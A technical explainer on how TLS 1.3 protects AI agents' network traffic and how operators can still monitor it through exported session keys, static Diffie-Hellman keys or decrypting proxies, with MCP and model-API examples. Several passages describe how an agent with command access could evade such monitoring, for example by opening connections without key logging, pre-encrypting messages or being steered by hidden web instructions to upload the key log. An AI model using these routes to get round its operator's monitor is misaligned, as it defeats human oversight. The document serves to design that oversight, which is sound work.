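# Encrypted connections and authorised monitoring of AI agents' network traffic

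## What TLS hides from someone watching the network, and what it leaves visible

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts and authenticates most connections on the internet. It runs between two programs, such as a browser and a web server, and keeps anyone on the path between them from reading or altering what they exchange. AI agents rely on it too. An agent is software that runs a language model in a loop. The model proposes an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. Unless the model and all its tools run on one machine, the loop sends messages across a network, and TLS normally protects them.

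The organisation running an agent often wants a record of those messages, for example to find out which customer files the agent opened or whether instructions hidden in a web page diverted it from its task. Equipment on the network can record them from outside the agent's machine, where a misbehaving agent cannot easily switch it off. But the designers of TLS set out to make such recordings useless to whoever holds them. The details of the protocol determine whether the organisation can let its own monitor read the traffic while keeping it from eavesdroppers.

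### Copying packets as they pass

Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks whose headers carry the source and destination addresses. Passive sniffing means copying packets as they pass, without altering them or taking part in the connection. An engineer can do this with a network tap, a device on the cable that duplicates the signal, or with a mirror port, a switch setting that copies selected traffic to a monitoring machine. Programs such as tcpdump and Wireshark record the packets that reach the machine they run on. Wireshark also decodes common protocols and joins the packets of a connection into a continuous stream.

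Anyone capturing traffic on an unencrypted connection can read everything sent over it. If an agent calls a tool over plain HTTP, the web protocol without encryption, the capture contains the address of the page or service, the headers, any access token in them, the request and the reply. A thief tapping the same cable can read all of this too.

Most routine monitoring needs much less than the full contents of packets. RIPE Labs, the blog of the European internet registry, describes a survey in which service providers relied mostly on packet headers. When they needed more to diagnose a fault, they asked the customer for a capture taken near the customer's own edge of the network. Companies and data centres sometimes inspect the contents of packets on their own networks to detect intrusions or leaks and to debug applications. Monitoring an agent usually requires the contents too, because an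 address and a byte count do not show which customer's file the agent opened.

### How TLS 1.3 sets up a connection

Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* defines the current version of TLS. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published it in July 2026 as RFC 9846. It is a minor update of the 2018 specification, RFC 8446, and keeps the version number. A TLS connection has exactly two endpoints, the client that opens it and the server that answers. It starts with a handshake in which the two agree on keys.

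The client first makes a key pair for this connection only. It picks a random private number *a* and computes a public value *A* = *a*·*G*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and the dot stands for multiplication on that curve. It sends *A* in a message called the ClientHello, together with the ciphers it supports and, usually, the name of the server it wants. The server picks its own random number *b* and returns *B* = *b*·*G* in a ServerHello. Now each side multiplies its own private number by the other side's public value, and both arrive at the same result:

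*a*·*B* = *b*·*A* = *ab*·*G*

A sniffer has copied the public keys *A* and *B*, but computing the private keys *a* or *b* from them is impractical on a well-chosen curve. *The Illustrated TLS 1.3 Connection*, a byte-by-byte walk through one session, shows this exchange with 32-byte private keys. The client and server separately compute the same 32-byte secret.

Both sides then feed the shared secret and a hash of the messages sent so far into a key derivation function. The first keys it produces encrypt everything in the handshake after the ServerHello, including the server's certificate, which ties the server's name to a long-term public key. The server signs the handshake up to that point to show that it holds the matching private key. An attacker who had substituted a different key share would need a signature over the altered handshake, which they could not produce without the server's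 private key. Finally, each side sends a check value computed over the whole exchange.

From the same chain of secrets the endpoints now derive the session keys for the actual data. There is one traffic secret per direction. In simplified notation, for data from the client:

client traffic secret = Derive(main secret, "c ap traffic", handshake messages)

client write key = Expand(client traffic secret, "key")

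The server's side uses a different label, so it gets a different key. Someone who obtains only the client's traffic secret can therefore read an agent's requests but not the answers. The endpoints can refresh these keys during a long connection by computing each new traffic secret from the one before. This protects earlier data once the endpoints have deleted the old keys, but Rescorla points out that an attacker who learns one traffic secret can compute all the later ones on that connection.

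TLS sends data in records of at most 16,384 bytes of content, so a long prompt takes several. It encrypts each record and adds an authentication tag, a short value that the receiver recomputes with the key. If even one bit has changed in transit, the check fails and the receiver must close the connection. A device on the path can still delay or drop an agent's messages, but it cannot change them without the receiver detecting it.

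In TLS 1.3, the server's long-term key is used only for signing, never for encrypting session keys. This gives the protocol forward secrecy, which means an attacker who records an agent's traffic today and steals the server's key next year can't use it to decrypt the recording. Older versions of TLS also allowed a key exchange without forward secrecy, and some companies had built their monitoring on it. APNIC's *Network monitoring is dead… What now?* (2018) warned operators that passive monitoring with static server keys would stop working, while inspection at a proxy that terminates the TLS connection would continue to work.

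Forward secrecy requires the endpoints to erase the private numbers *a* and *b*, the shared secret and nearly everything derived from it. If they keep any of this, Rescorla notes, they have in effect created another long-term key that somebody must guard. RFC 9846 also forbids using the same key share for more than one connection, which the 2018 text did not forbid. If a client reconnects to a server by reusing a secret from their previous session, without a fresh key exchange, the new connection lacks forward secrecy. Data that a client sends in its first message, before the handshake is complete, also has weaker protection.

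### What stays readable on the wire

The ClientHello and ServerHello cross the network unencrypted because the two sides do not share a key yet. The most revealing item in them is the server name, which the client sends because one machine often hosts many sites at a single address and needs the name to choose the right certificate. A sniffer on an office network can therefore usually list which model providers and tool services the office's agents contact, and when, but it cannot read what they exchange.

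A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), hides the server name. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) specifies it as RFC 9849, a proposed standard since March 2026. The operator of a group of servers publishes a public key, typically through DNS, the system that translates names into addresses. The client encrypts its real ClientHello with that key and places it inside an outer ClientHello that carries harmless values, such as a public name that all the operator's sites share. If the server can decrypt the inner message, it uses that message to continue the handshake. If it cannot, the client sends no application data on that connection and may try again with an updated key.

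ECH hides which site a client is visiting among those that share the same provider and configuration, but it does not hide the provider. An MCP server alone at its own address gains little from ECH, because the address identifies it. An unencrypted DNS lookup just before the connection also reveals the server's name. Rescorla and colleagues note that administrators may be able to disable ECH by policy on company-managed machines.

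| Item | Without ECH | With ECH |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and ports of both machines | visible | visible |
| Name of the server | visible in the ClientHello | hidden; the provider's public name is visible |
| Application protocols the client offers | visible | real list hidden |
| DNS lookup of the server's name | visible unless DNS is encrypted | visible unless DNS is encrypted |
| Server's certificate | hidden | hidden |
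| Web path, HTTP headers, prompts, tool calls, results | hidden | hidden |
| Number, size, timing and direction of records | visible | visible |

The last row lists the metadata that no form of TLS removes by default. An endpoint may pad its records to disguise their length, but the specification lets applications decide when and how much to pad. Without padding, the size and timing of records can reveal more about their contents than one might expect.

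### An agent's two kinds of traffic

One kind of agent traffic runs between the agent and its model. The agent program sends a request to the model's API, the interface through which programs use the model. The request contains the prompt, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. The reply contains text and, often, a tool call, which is a structured request to have a program or service do something. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists the routes this traffic can take. An agent may connect to the model's developer directly, or go through a cloud platform, a reseller of many companies' models, or a relay under an unrelated name. A model running on the agent's own machine produces no external traffic.

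Their study also shows that a network sniffer can see an encrypted connection to an API but cannot identify which program on the machine opened it. The API is often behind a content delivery network, a set of servers shared by many unrelated services. Canale and Soulis wrote a detector that runs on the machine itself, but even that could attribute connections behind a shared network only while Windows still had the DNS lookup cached, which was for one to five minutes.

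The other kind of traffic runs between the agent and its tools. Much of it now follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the notes for the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client inside the agent calls them. The messages are in JSON, a text format for structured data, and MCP defines two standard ways of carrying them.

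With standard input and output (stdio), the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client writes each message as one line to the server's input and reads replies from its output. The operating system passes these lines between the two programs without creating network packets, so a network tap has no traffic to record, encrypted or not. If the tool then contacts an outside service, that does produce packets, but they belong to a different connection and need not resemble the original tool call.

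With Streamable HTTP, the server runs as an independent process, usually on another machine, and the client sends each message as a separate HTTP request. The server responds with either a single JSON object or a stream of events that ends in the result. If the server has an https address, TLS encrypts all of these requests and responses. When the client and server share a machine, the standard recommends that the server accept only local connections. Packets sent over those connections never leave the machine, but tcpdump running there can still record them.

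The two kinds of traffic overlap. A tool call appears in the model's reply before the agent carries it out, and the tool's result normally goes back to the model in the next request. A monitor that could read the connection to a remote model would therefore also learn about most stdio calls. However, it would see only the call in the model's reply and the result the agent program sent back, which don't prove what the tool received or did.

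### One tool call, as a sniffer records it

Suppose a sales agent looks up a customer by email address through an MCP server. Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, and in the text form of HTTP, it could send this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: crm.example.com
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: find_customer
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Content-Type: application/json
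Content-Length: 308

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call",
"params":{"name":"find_customer",
"arguments":{"email":"ana@example.org"},
"_meta":{"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":{},
"io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion":"2026-07-28",
"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":{"name":"SalesAgent","version":"1.0"}}}}
```

On a connection without TLS, a sniffer would record exactly this text, including the customer's address.

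TLS turns HTTP data into a record in fixed steps. For example, with 240 bytes of data and no padding, TLS appends 1 byte for the content type, encrypts the data and that byte together, adds a 16-byte authentication tag and puts a 5-byte header in front. The record is 240 + 1 + 16 + 5 = 262 bytes long. Its unencrypted header reads 17 03 03 01 01 in hexadecimal. The 17 marks application data, the 03 03 is a leftover version number that never changes, and the 01 01 is the length of what follows, 257 bytes. *TLS 1.3 Traces* (Thomson, 2019) includes a complete sample session in which 50 bytes of data became a 72-byte record, which matches the same calculation.

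The customer lookup is longer. With its JSON on a single line it comes to 534 bytes, so if the client puts it all in one record, that record has 556. A sniffer would note something like this (the addresses and the encrypted bytes are invented):

```
14:02:11.418   10.0.4.17:51844 -> 203.0.113.20:443
17 03 03 02 27   9c 41 e0 7b 52 d8 16 af ...
```

Anyone reading the capture can tell that a certain machine sent 534 bytes of application data to a certain server at 14:02:11, because without padding the data's size is the record's size minus 22 bytes. Encryption hides the tool's name, the customer's address and even the use of MCP.

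Someone watching the network can't read the headers in the example that repeat the method and the tool's name, because TLS encrypts HTTP headers along with the rest of the request. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires these headers so that load balancers, gateways and monitoring tools can route and inspect requests without parsing the JSON. When the Model Context Protocol developers proposed them, they complained that load balancers had to end the TLS connection and then parse the whole message to find out which tool it named. The headers remove the need to parse the message, but load balancers still have to end the TLS connection to read them.

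### Two properties, and what the wire alone cannot give

The question about agents can now be put exactly. An organisation that wants confidentiality and monitoring together is asking for two properties:

1. Nobody except the two endpoints and the authorised monitor can recover the content of the agent's messages, even by recording every packet and stealing the server's long-term key later.
2. The authorised monitor can recover that content, as the endpoints actually exchanged it, for every connection it is supposed to cover.

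Packets alone cannot let an authorised monitor read an agent's messages while keeping them secret from eavesdroppers. If the monitor could read the messages from a recording of the packets and nothing else, an eavesdropper tapping the same cable could make the same recording and read them the same way. The monitor's permission makes no difference, because TLS defines only a client and a server and has no way to take that permission into account. RFC 9849 (Rescorla et al.) reflects this. Its example of a passive attacker is a middlebox, a device on the network path, that filters traffic by its unencrypted contents, and many companies run such devices on purpose.

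Being able to reroute or block packets does not help a monitor read the agent's traffic either. TLS is designed to keep its guarantees even against an attacker who controls the network completely. The monitor can open its own connection to the tool's server, but that connection will have different session keys from the agent's.

Only the endpoints of a TLS connection have the session keys and the plaintext, so a monitor can read the traffic only by getting one of these from an endpoint or by becoming an endpoint itself. An endpoint can give the monitor its session keys, which decrypt the recorded packets. It can also supply a copy of the messages from before encryption or after decryption, for example in a log. The monitor can become an endpoint by accepting the agent's connection itself and opening a second one to the real server, provided the agent's machine trusts the monitor's certificate.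 In each case, confidentiality depends on the monitor's own security as well as on TLS, since anyone who steals the keys or the copies can read the messages they cover.

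## Giving a monitor the keys: TLS 1.3 in company data centres

Companies gave monitors the keys to their own traffic long before they ran AI agents. A bank would encrypt the connections inside its data centre, copy the packets at a tap, and decrypt the copies on separate machines that looked for intrusions, fraud and faults. This is called passive decryption because the monitor uses keys from one of the endpoints but takes no part in the connection. TLS 1.3 removed the method many of these firms used for this, and their search for a replacement produced most of what is known about sharing TLS keys with a monitor.

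### How one RSA key opened all the recordings

In TLS 1.2, the client and server could agree on keys in several ways. In one of them, RSA key exchange, the client picks a random secret, encrypts it with the public key in the server's certificate and sends it to the server, which decrypts it with its private key. Both sides then derive the session keys from this secret and two random numbers they exchanged unencrypted, as de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot explain in *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020).

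A firm that copied the server's private key to its monitor could therefore read every connection made this way, including those it had recorded months earlier. The firm copied the key once per server, installed nothing on the clients and put no extra device in the traffic's path.

A thief who copied the private key could read the same recordings. The IETF decided that TLS 1.3 would offer only key exchanges with forward secrecy, which RSA key exchange lacks. Aviram's *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* describes a second weakness, Bleichenbacher's attack, in which the attacker sends a server altered ciphertexts and uses the server's responses to decrypt a recorded one. The countermeasure is so hard to implement correctly that new variants of the attack appear every few years, and one vulnerable machine endangers every other machine with the same key.

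### What the operators stood to lose

In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy wrote to the IETF's TLS working group for BITS, the technology policy division of a trade body for US financial companies. He asked the group to delay TLS 1.3 until it had adopted a workable substitute. BITS members used decrypted traffic to catch malware, data leaks and fraud, and to trace failing transactions through many layers of equipment. The law also required them to keep the communications of brokers and some other employees in readable form. Kennedy later added that a firm could fire an employee who got around the controls, but would still be liable for the missing record.

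An operator from outside banking shared the banks' concern. In the mailing-list thread *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* (2016), he wrote that his firm had not wanted to spend millions on networks for debugging but had learned from bad experience that it needed them.

In his letter, Kennedy rejected three substitutes. Monitoring software on every machine is much harder to keep running than one network appliance, and the supervised broker has physical access to the machine and can tamper with it. Exporting the keys of each connection is difficult on a busy server, where nobody knows in advance which connection will matter. Decrypting proxies add delay and another point of failure at every layer where the firm wants to inspect traffic.

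The point about tampering matters most for AI agents. An agent that can run commands is in much the same position as Kennedy's broker, since it partly controls the machine that would report on it. Banghart's *TLS 1.3 Impact to Enterprise Security*, slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that a compromised machine "can disguise its behavior". Attackers often switch off logging when they break in, or edit the logs before they leave, but they would have to break into a second system to edit packets copied at a tap. Banghart conceded that inspection devices give attackers one more target and reveal little of what happens inside a machine. NIST has since accepted much of this argument. Its *Risk and Compliance Management* says that sophisticated attackers often start by disabling or evading the security tools on a machine.

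The working group refused. Kenny Paterson, a cryptographer, replied, "We're trying to build a more secure internet." He also told the banks they were late, because the group was on its fifteenth draft and had removed RSA key exchange about a dozen drafts earlier. In *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3*, Hugo Krawczyk suggested that anyone who had a problem with forward secrecy should simply not use it. Another participant asked whether weakening cryptography to catch insiders would invite rarer but larger insider attacks. That worry is reasonable, because a monitor that holds every server's private keys is an obvious target for a dishonest employee.

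Operators who wanted to do without forward secrecy had to stay on TLS 1.2. *TLS 1.3 Wiretapping* (2017), on Tim Bray's blog *ongoing*, quotes the case for doing so, which was that the older version supported what the operators were doing and, used correctly, was secure as far as anyone knew. That case is weaker now. In 2026 the IETF published Aviram's document as RFC 10015, which forbids RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2 as well. A private data centre can ignore the rule, but it will find fewer products that support the old method. It will also miss the quantum-resistant algorithms that, according to NIST's *Now Available*, come with TLS 1.3.

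### Reusing a Diffie-Hellman key

Some operators then proposed that the server use the same private number for many connections, rather than a fresh one for each, and give the monitor a copy. TLS 1.3's messages would not change.

An example with small numbers shows why this works. It uses the older form of Diffie-Hellman, which raises numbers to powers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime. Here the prime is 23 and the starting value is 5.

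| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Server picks 15 and computes its public value | 5^15 mod 23 | 19 |
| Client picks 6 and computes its public value | 5^6 mod 23 | 8 |
| Client combines its 6 with the server's 19 | 19^6 mod 23 | 2 |
| Server combines its 15 with the client's 8 | 8^15 mod 23 | 2 |

The monitor has the server's private number, 15, and reads the client's public number, 8, from the recorded ClientHello. It computes 8^15 mod 23 = 2, as the server did, without needing the client's private number, 6. It then derives the session keys from the 2 and the recorded handshake. An eavesdropper with only the public numbers, 8 and 19, would have to work out one of the private numbers, which is easy by trial and error with numbers this small but impractical at the sizes real connections use.

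Suppose a second client picks 3 and sends 5^3 mod 23 = 10. If the server is still using 15, the monitor computes 10^15 mod 23 = 5, and the second client gets the same result from 19^3 mod 23. The monitor can now decrypt both connections using 15. If the server had picked a fresh number for the second connection, the monitor could not have used 15 to decrypt it.

The clients need no new software. They cannot detect the arrangement from a single connection, because 19 looks like any other public value. A client would have to connect again and notice that the value is still 19.

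The IETF discussed the idea at length and declined to standardise it. Its supporters took it to ETSI, a European standards body, which published a specification called eTLS in October 2018. After the IETF objected to the use of the name TLS, ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security (ETS). The specification covers companies that control both ends of a connection, only the servers, or only the clients. According to a 2019 paper from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, it also requires somebody to tell the client's user, by technical or procedural means, that a static key is in use.

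The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called ETS "Extra Terrible Security". It argued that public websites might adopt the weaker exchange, on purpose or by accident, and expose billions of people's data for the convenience of a few companies. It also thought operators should instead log the data on the servers they control, where they can leave out passwords and other things that nobody should keep.

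Stephen Farrell, in *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management* (2018), complained that the IETF had considered the matter for more than a year and found no consensus even to begin such work. Gillmor (2018), in *TLS clients should reject static Diffie-Hellman*, wanted clients to refuse servers that reuse keys. The first version of his draft listed limited cryptanalysis as a problem, because researchers had studied TLS 1.3 as specified and not this variant. The draft expired in 2019, but the concern was justified. Aviram describes practical attacks on older TLS software in which the attacker repeatedly sends a server values that are not valid points on the curve and works out the reused key from the answers.

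EFF's alternative does not answer Banghart's objection, because a compromised server can write false logs. EFF's concern about where a static key might end up is better founded, since nothing in the protocol keeps the key inside a data centre. Two other proposals were meant to reduce the harm. One, mentioned in the Center's paper, was a TLS extension that let the client agree to passive decryption. The other, Pomcor's *Protocol-Level Details of the TLS 1.3 Visibility Solution* (2020), had the server derive a different key for each connection from a secret it shared with the monitor. This avoids reusing a key share, but anyone who stole the shared secret could also derive the keys.

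### What a thief can read

The server can also pick fresh numbers, as it is meant to in TLS, and save each connection's session keys for the monitor. How much safer this is depends on how long the firm keeps the keys.

Suppose a server accepts 1,000 short connections an hour, day and night. A thief has recorded all its traffic for 30 days and breaks in at noon on the thirtieth day.

| What the thief steals | Recorded connections the thief can read | Later connections |
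|---|---|---|
| The server's long-term signing key, where the server uses fresh keys | none | none by sniffing; the thief can pose as the server to clients whose traffic they can reroute |
| A Diffie-Hellman key that the server changes at midnight | 12,000 | 12,000 more before midnight |
| An archive of all those daily keys | 708,000 | 12,000 more before midnight |
| A log of session keys that the firm deletes after an hour | 1,000 | only the rest of connections still open |
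| A log of session keys that the firm keeps for 30 days | 708,000 | only the rest of connections still open |

These figures are for a single theft. A thief who stays on the machine can keep copying new keys or read the plaintext directly. The keys are useless without the recorded traffic, so storing the two on separate systems with separate administrators gives a firm some protection.

Changing the Diffie-Hellman key every hour would reduce the number of connections that one stolen key exposes in a day from 24,000 to 1,000. But if the firm wants to read old recordings, it must archive the old keys, and frequent changes then give very little protection against someone who gets into the archive.

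### NIST's laboratory builds

Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) set out to show that firms could move to TLS 1.3 and still read their internal traffic. Their final guide, NIST Special Publication 1800-37, appeared in September 2025. Its authors include staff of JPMorgan Chase, US Bank and companies that make decryption products. The guide is good evidence that its methods work, but its authors were unlikely to conclude that firms should do without them.

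NIST's *Build Implementation* describes four builds. The first uses what NIST calls bounded-lifetime Diffie-Hellman keys. Each key pair lasts for a period that the firm chooses. Before the period begins, a central key platform generates the pair and sends it to the server and to a decryptor. A tap copies the packets, and the decryptor computes the session keys as the monitor with the number 15 did above. It then passes the plaintext to an analysis system.

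A separate system stores the encrypted packets for later investigations. When an analyst selects a connection, this system sends the handshake data to the key platform, which calculates and returns the session keys for that connection alone. The storage system never holds the reusable key, so an attacker who breaks into it gets mostly ciphertext.

A monitor in this scheme needs no signing key. NIST's risk chapter counts that as an advantage over the old RSA arrangement, in which the monitor could impersonate the server. But the laboratory setup did not have this advantage. The steps in NIST's *E.2 Architecture Implementation* include uploading each server's certificate and key to the decryptor, which would not decrypt traffic from servers missing from its list. Anyone who took over the decryptor could have impersonated every server on that list.

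In the second build, the server uses fresh keys. A program on the server captures each new connection's session key and sends it to the decryptor with the client random, a 32-byte number that the client sends unencrypted in its ClientHello. The decryptor matches keys to connections by finding the same number in the copied packets. The program also stores the key on the key platform for later use. This build works with any version of TLS and any cipher. The other two builds use decrypting proxies, which NIST had demonstrated only on live traffic when it wrote the description.

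NIST's *Functional Demonstrations* lists twelve events that NIST chose to test what a monitor could do with the plaintext. They range from spotting expired certificates and tracing errors between servers to finding malicious content and data theft. In one, the monitor detects traffic that it unexpectedly cannot decrypt. This partly addresses the problem of the compromised machine. The monitor cannot read a TLS connection that malware opens with its own keys, but it can detect that something on the machine is using keys the monitor was never given.

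NIST tells firms to keep stored keys away from anyone outside the data centre, to give each person and program only the access it needs, and to encrypt keys in storage and in transit. In the laboratory, a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for keys, protected the master key, and keys travelled only over a dedicated network. NIST also says firms should normally share session keys only inside data centres, because anyone who holds them can read all the traffic and impersonate the endpoints. The project did not focus on outbound connections or on traffic across the public internet.

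Newhouse and colleagues describe the builds as standards-compliant. The first build, which uses bounded-lifetime keys, was compliant when they published, but the July 2026 revision of TLS 1.3 banned the reuse of key shares, so a firm that adopts this build departs from the current standard. The build with exported session keys is unaffected by the ban because the two endpoints follow the protocol normally.

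### The key-log file

Developers have exported session keys for years through a plain text file. Many TLS programs write their secrets to this file if someone sets the SSLKEYLOGFILE environment variable before starting them, and Wireshark can then use the file to decrypt captured traffic. *The SSLKEYLOGFILE Format for TLS* (Thomson, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines the format. The IETF published it as RFC 9850 in July 2026 with informational status, which is lower than that of a proposed standard.

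Each line holds a label, the client random and one secret. Two lines from the sample file that Thomson and colleagues provide, with the long values shortened, look like this:

```
CLIENT_TRAFFIC_SECRET_0 cf34899b...b43593a0 e9ca165b...51a34c02
SERVER_TRAFFIC_SECRET_0 cf34899b...b43593a0 4f93c61a...2f90071a
```

Both lines have the same client random, so they belong to the same connection. The first secret decrypts what the client sent and the second decrypts what the server sent, including anything sent after the endpoints refresh their keys. At full length the two lines take 308 bytes, so the server in the table above would add about 7 megabytes of these lines a day. NIST warns that the volume can become very large because it grows with every connection, but this is more of a problem for banks than for a company with a few hundred agents.

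RFC 9850 says the mechanism "MUST NOT be used in a production system". Thomson and colleagues intend it for systems where TLS protects only test data, and they advise developers to leave the mechanism out of release builds.

Some IETF participants did not want the document at all. The working group's first call to adopt it, in late 2022, drew too little support. In 2025 Andrei Popov wrote that such documents "effectively standardize a backdoor". Huitema (2025) predicted that key logging would spread when a support desk wanted a customer to switch it on, found that the released version lacked it, and asked the developers to include it for everyone. In the same discussion, Thomas Bellebaum, thinking more of abusive partners than of spies, showed that someone with brief access to a Linux machine could use about three lines of commands to turn on key logging and packet capture and mail out the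 results.

NIST's description of the exported-key build says it maintains forward secrecy, while RFC 9850 says the guarantee does not hold if someone records the keys. NIST is right that someone who steals the server's long-term key still cannot decrypt any traffic, and that one connection's key cannot decrypt another connection's traffic. But as long as the key log exists, it can unlock past traffic, which forward secrecy should prevent. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reconciled the two positions in 2019 by saying that forward secrecy for a given period begins once everyone has permanently deleted that period's keys. John Mattsson took a similar position on the IETF's mailing list in 2023, ruling out static keys altogether and accepting exported session keys only if the monitor does not store them for long.

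### Why the keys also allow forgery

TLS encrypts records with symmetric ciphers, so anyone who has the key to decrypt a record can also use it to encrypt one and compute a correct authentication tag.

In the customer lookup from the previous section, someone who held the client's traffic secret and controlled a router on the path could replace the record carrying the request for ana@example.org with one carrying a request for another customer or a call to another tool. They would have to encrypt the new record under the right record number, which they could find by counting records. The server would accept it as the agent's own request.

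A monitor behind a passive tap receives only copies of the traffic and cannot insert anything, but a thief who stole its keys could forge traffic from a point on the network where insertion is possible. Handing over the keys only after each connection closes would prevent live forgery, but it would also prevent live monitoring. The monitor could still fabricate a recording and produce keys that decrypt it. A decrypted capture therefore doesn't prove to an outsider what an agent sent, unless somebody the monitor does not control saved a copy or a hash of the encrypted packets before the monitor got the keys.

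How much power the monitor gets depends on which secrets the endpoint exports. In TLS 1.2 the file contains a master secret, and anyone who holds it can read the data, resume the connection and impersonate either side. In TLS 1.3 the two lines above are enough to read the data. The format has a third line for the exporter secret, which some applications use for authentication, so an agent's operator has good reason to leave it out.

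### Agents that call somebody else's server

If the sales agent's MCP server belongs to the same company, the company can install NIST's key-capturing program on it. But the TLS server at the other end of the agent's connection to the model usually belongs to the model's developer, a cloud company or a content delivery network, so the agent's operator can't install anything there or choose its keys. The provider could hardly share a reused Diffie-Hellman key, because that key would also decrypt every other customer's connections.

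So the keys have to come from the agent's side, and exporting session keys is the only one of these methods left. In principle the agent could reuse its own private number, since a monitor that has the client's private number, 6, and the server's recorded public value, 19, can also compute the shared secret, 2. But the current specification forbids that as well, and a repeated key share on the public internet would let anyone capturing the traffic link the agent's connections.

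An operator that does this has little official backing. NIST ran its capture programs on servers inside a data centre, and RFC 9850 rules out using the key-log file in production. But it is technically easy. A participant in the 2025 discussion pointed out that OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, always offers a function that gives a program its own keys, even though the normal build leaves out the environment variable.

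Covering every connection is difficult, because an agent that can run commands may start a program without the variable, or write one with a TLS library that never logs keys. The operator can catch this by comparing the client randoms in the ClientHellos that the tap recorded with those in the key log. The monitor cannot read a connection that is missing from the log, but a firewall could cut it off. If the machine supplies a wrong key, the authentication tags will not match. An agent could still encrypt a message before passing it to TLS, in which case the monitor would decrypt the record and find more ciphertext.

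Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) complicates the comparison. When a connection uses it, the traffic secrets are logged with the client random from the encrypted inner ClientHello, while the tap captures the one in the outer message. The log must then also include the ECH secret, so that the monitor can decrypt the inner message and match the two client randoms.

The log needs protection from the agent. Instructions hidden in a web page might cause the agent to upload the file, and an eavesdropper who had recorded the traffic could then decrypt any connection whose keys are in it. Thomson and colleagues mention that some systems can direct the log to a special file that passes each line straight to another program without storing it. A collector running under a different account or on a different machine could receive the keys that way.

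Decryption also gives the monitor credentials. Each request to the model contains the access token through which the operator is billed, and requests to tools may contain passwords. An application can remove these before it writes a log, but a packet capture keeps everything that was sent. An operator that exports keys should therefore delete the keys on a schedule. After that it can't read the older recordings either, so it has to decide beforehand how far back an investigation might need to go.

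## Proxies that decrypt and re-encrypt an agent's traffic

A decrypting proxy answers the agent in the server's place and opens a second connection to the real server, so it doesn't need anyone to supply session keys. Kennedy's banks disliked such proxies because each one adds delay and another point of failure. But unlike passive decryption with a server's keys, proxies work with servers that belong to somebody else, such as a model provider, and can stop a request before it arrives.

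### One connection becomes two

Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, describe how these products typically work. If a company puts one between its sales agent and the customer database at crm.example.com, the steps are roughly these:

1. The company creates its own certificate authority (CA), which consists of a key pair and a root certificate containing the public key. It adds the root certificate to the trust store of the agent's machine, the list of authorities whose signatures programs there accept.
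2. The agent tries to open a TLS connection to crm.example.com, and the connection reaches the proxy instead.
3. The proxy opens its own TLS connection to the real server and checks the server's certificate.
4. The proxy makes a new certificate for crm.example.com with a public key of its own, signs it with the CA's private key and presents it to the agent.
5. The agent finds that an authority in its trust store signed the certificate, and completes the handshake with the proxy.
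6. The proxy decrypts each request with the keys of the first connection, inspects it, and encrypts it again with the keys of the second. Replies travel the same way in reverse.

The forged certificates need not last long. Microsoft's inspection service, for example, issues short-lived ones for each website that somebody visits.

In the customer lookup, the proxy can read the tool's name, the email address, any access token and the customer's record in the reply. It can also change any of this data without the server detecting it. Anyone who relies on the proxy's log therefore has to trust that the proxy forwarded what it logged.

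A proxy that decrypts and re-encrypts traffic has more power than most monitors need. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot would prefer to limit that power, for example by letting a monitor read messages but not alter them, or see the path of a request but not its body. They say custom root certificates are popular because they are easy to deploy, since the server's owner doesn't have to agree or change anything.

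Someone tapping the cable on either side of the proxy still gets only ciphertext. If both connections use TLS 1.3 with fresh keys, they have forward secrecy, so someone who steals the CA's private key can't use it to decrypt recorded traffic. But the thief could use that key to make a certificate for any site, and every machine with the company's root certificate would accept it.

The operator also has to make sure that traffic reaches the proxy. Anthropic's guide to deploying its agents securely describes the usual method, setting the HTTP_PROXY and HTTPS_PROXY environment variables. A program that obeys them first sends the proxy a CONNECT request naming the host it wants, so Encrypted Client Hello does not hide the host from the proxy. Common tools such as curl, pip, npm and git obey the variables, but some programs ignore them and connect directly, as the fetch function in Node.js, a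 system for running JavaScript, does unless support is turned on. To catch such programs, an operator can have the firewall redirect all outbound connections to a transparent proxy, which accepts connections addressed to other machines.

### Pinned keys and client certificates

Some programs refuse the proxy's certificate even when the machine trusts its issuer. A program with certificate pinning accepts only a particular key or issuer for a given server. The proxy's certificate has a different key, so the program closes the connection.

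Browser makers chose to allow interception by proxies whose root certificate an administrator had installed. Durumeric and colleagues point out that Chrome, Firefox and Safari enforced pins only when the certificate came from an authority that shipped with the browser or operating system. A command-line tool or software kit with its own hard-coded pin may not make this exception. Its operator then has to either stop using the tool or exempt the server it connects to from inspection, in which case the monitor gets only ciphertext.

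Interception also breaks mutual TLS, in which the client as well as the server must prove its identity with a certificate. The client does this by signing the messages of its own handshake, which in this case is with the proxy. The proxy's handshake with the real server contains different random numbers and key shares, so the agent's signature is not valid there. The operator can either give the proxy the agent's certificate and private key or exempt the server from interception. Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* covers both custom CAs and client certificates for its coding agent, Claude Code, so a company may well want to use both.

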